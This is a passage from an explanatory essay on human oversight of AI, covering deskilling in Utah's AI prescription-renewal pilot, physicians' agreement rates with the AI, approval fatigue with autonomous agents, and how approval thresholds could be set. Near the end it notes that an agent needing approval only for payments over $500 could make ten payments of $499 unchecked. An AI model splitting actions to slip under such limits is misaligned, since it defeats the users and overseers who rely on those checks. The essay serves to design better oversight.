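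Loss of skill matters most when an organisation has to return to full human review. Utah requires this after a severe event, and at 1,000 prescriptions a month it would raise the physicians' work from five hours to 100. Nolla would need enough physicians who could still judge acne from photographs. If its physicians also treat acne elsewhere, loss of skill is less of a worry than it is in a hospital where the AI helps with every case. Such a hospital could have each doctor do some cases without the AI and track the results, although neither colonoscopy study tested whether regular practice preserves skill.

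### When agents act without waiting

An AI agent might find a flight, pay for it and email the itinerary without asking anyone. Utah's pilot programs will be nearly as autonomous once the AI can send prescriptions by itself. Stanford HAI's *Utah’s Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* predicts that the renewal program will become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine.

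Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can choose not to act on it. An agent that acts immediately removes that chance, and a mistake in one step can affect every later step. If it misreads the date of a meeting, it may book the wrong flight, then a hotel for the wrong night, before the user looks. The user's protection then depends on what the agent is unable to do, how easily someone can reverse its actions, and how soon anybody notices the mistake.

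An alternative is to make the agent ask before every action, but this gives the user little chance to learn that approving requests without reading them is risky. Suppose the agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who spends 20 seconds reading each request will need about five and a half hours, on average, to find a harmful one. Clicking "Approve" without reading does no harm in the other 999 cases.

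Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The 9 percent they rejected is some evidence that they weren't approving everything automatically.

ICT&health reports that agreement rose to 97 percent after a second physician's review. The second physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the disagreements. The first physicians may have been too strict, or the second ones too lenient. If the second physicians reviewed only disagreements, agreement could only rise, because nobody would have rechecked the approvals. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review.

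The physicians were making a familiar decision in a pilot that the state was watching. An office worker approving an agent's fiftieth file change of the day has less reason to look closely. The renewal figures also don't show whether the physicians became less careful over time. A deployer could test for this among its own users by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse, such as sending a dummy file to the wrong client, and comparing how often they refuse in the first week and in the tenth.

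Users would probably give each approval request more attention if they received fewer. An agent could read files and draft emails freely, but need approval to pay money, delete records or write to anyone outside the organisation. If that reduces 100 requests a day to three, the user can spend two minutes on each and still save nearly half an hour. The limits should cover totals as well as single actions, since an agent that needs approval only for payments over $500 could make ten payments of $499 without approval.
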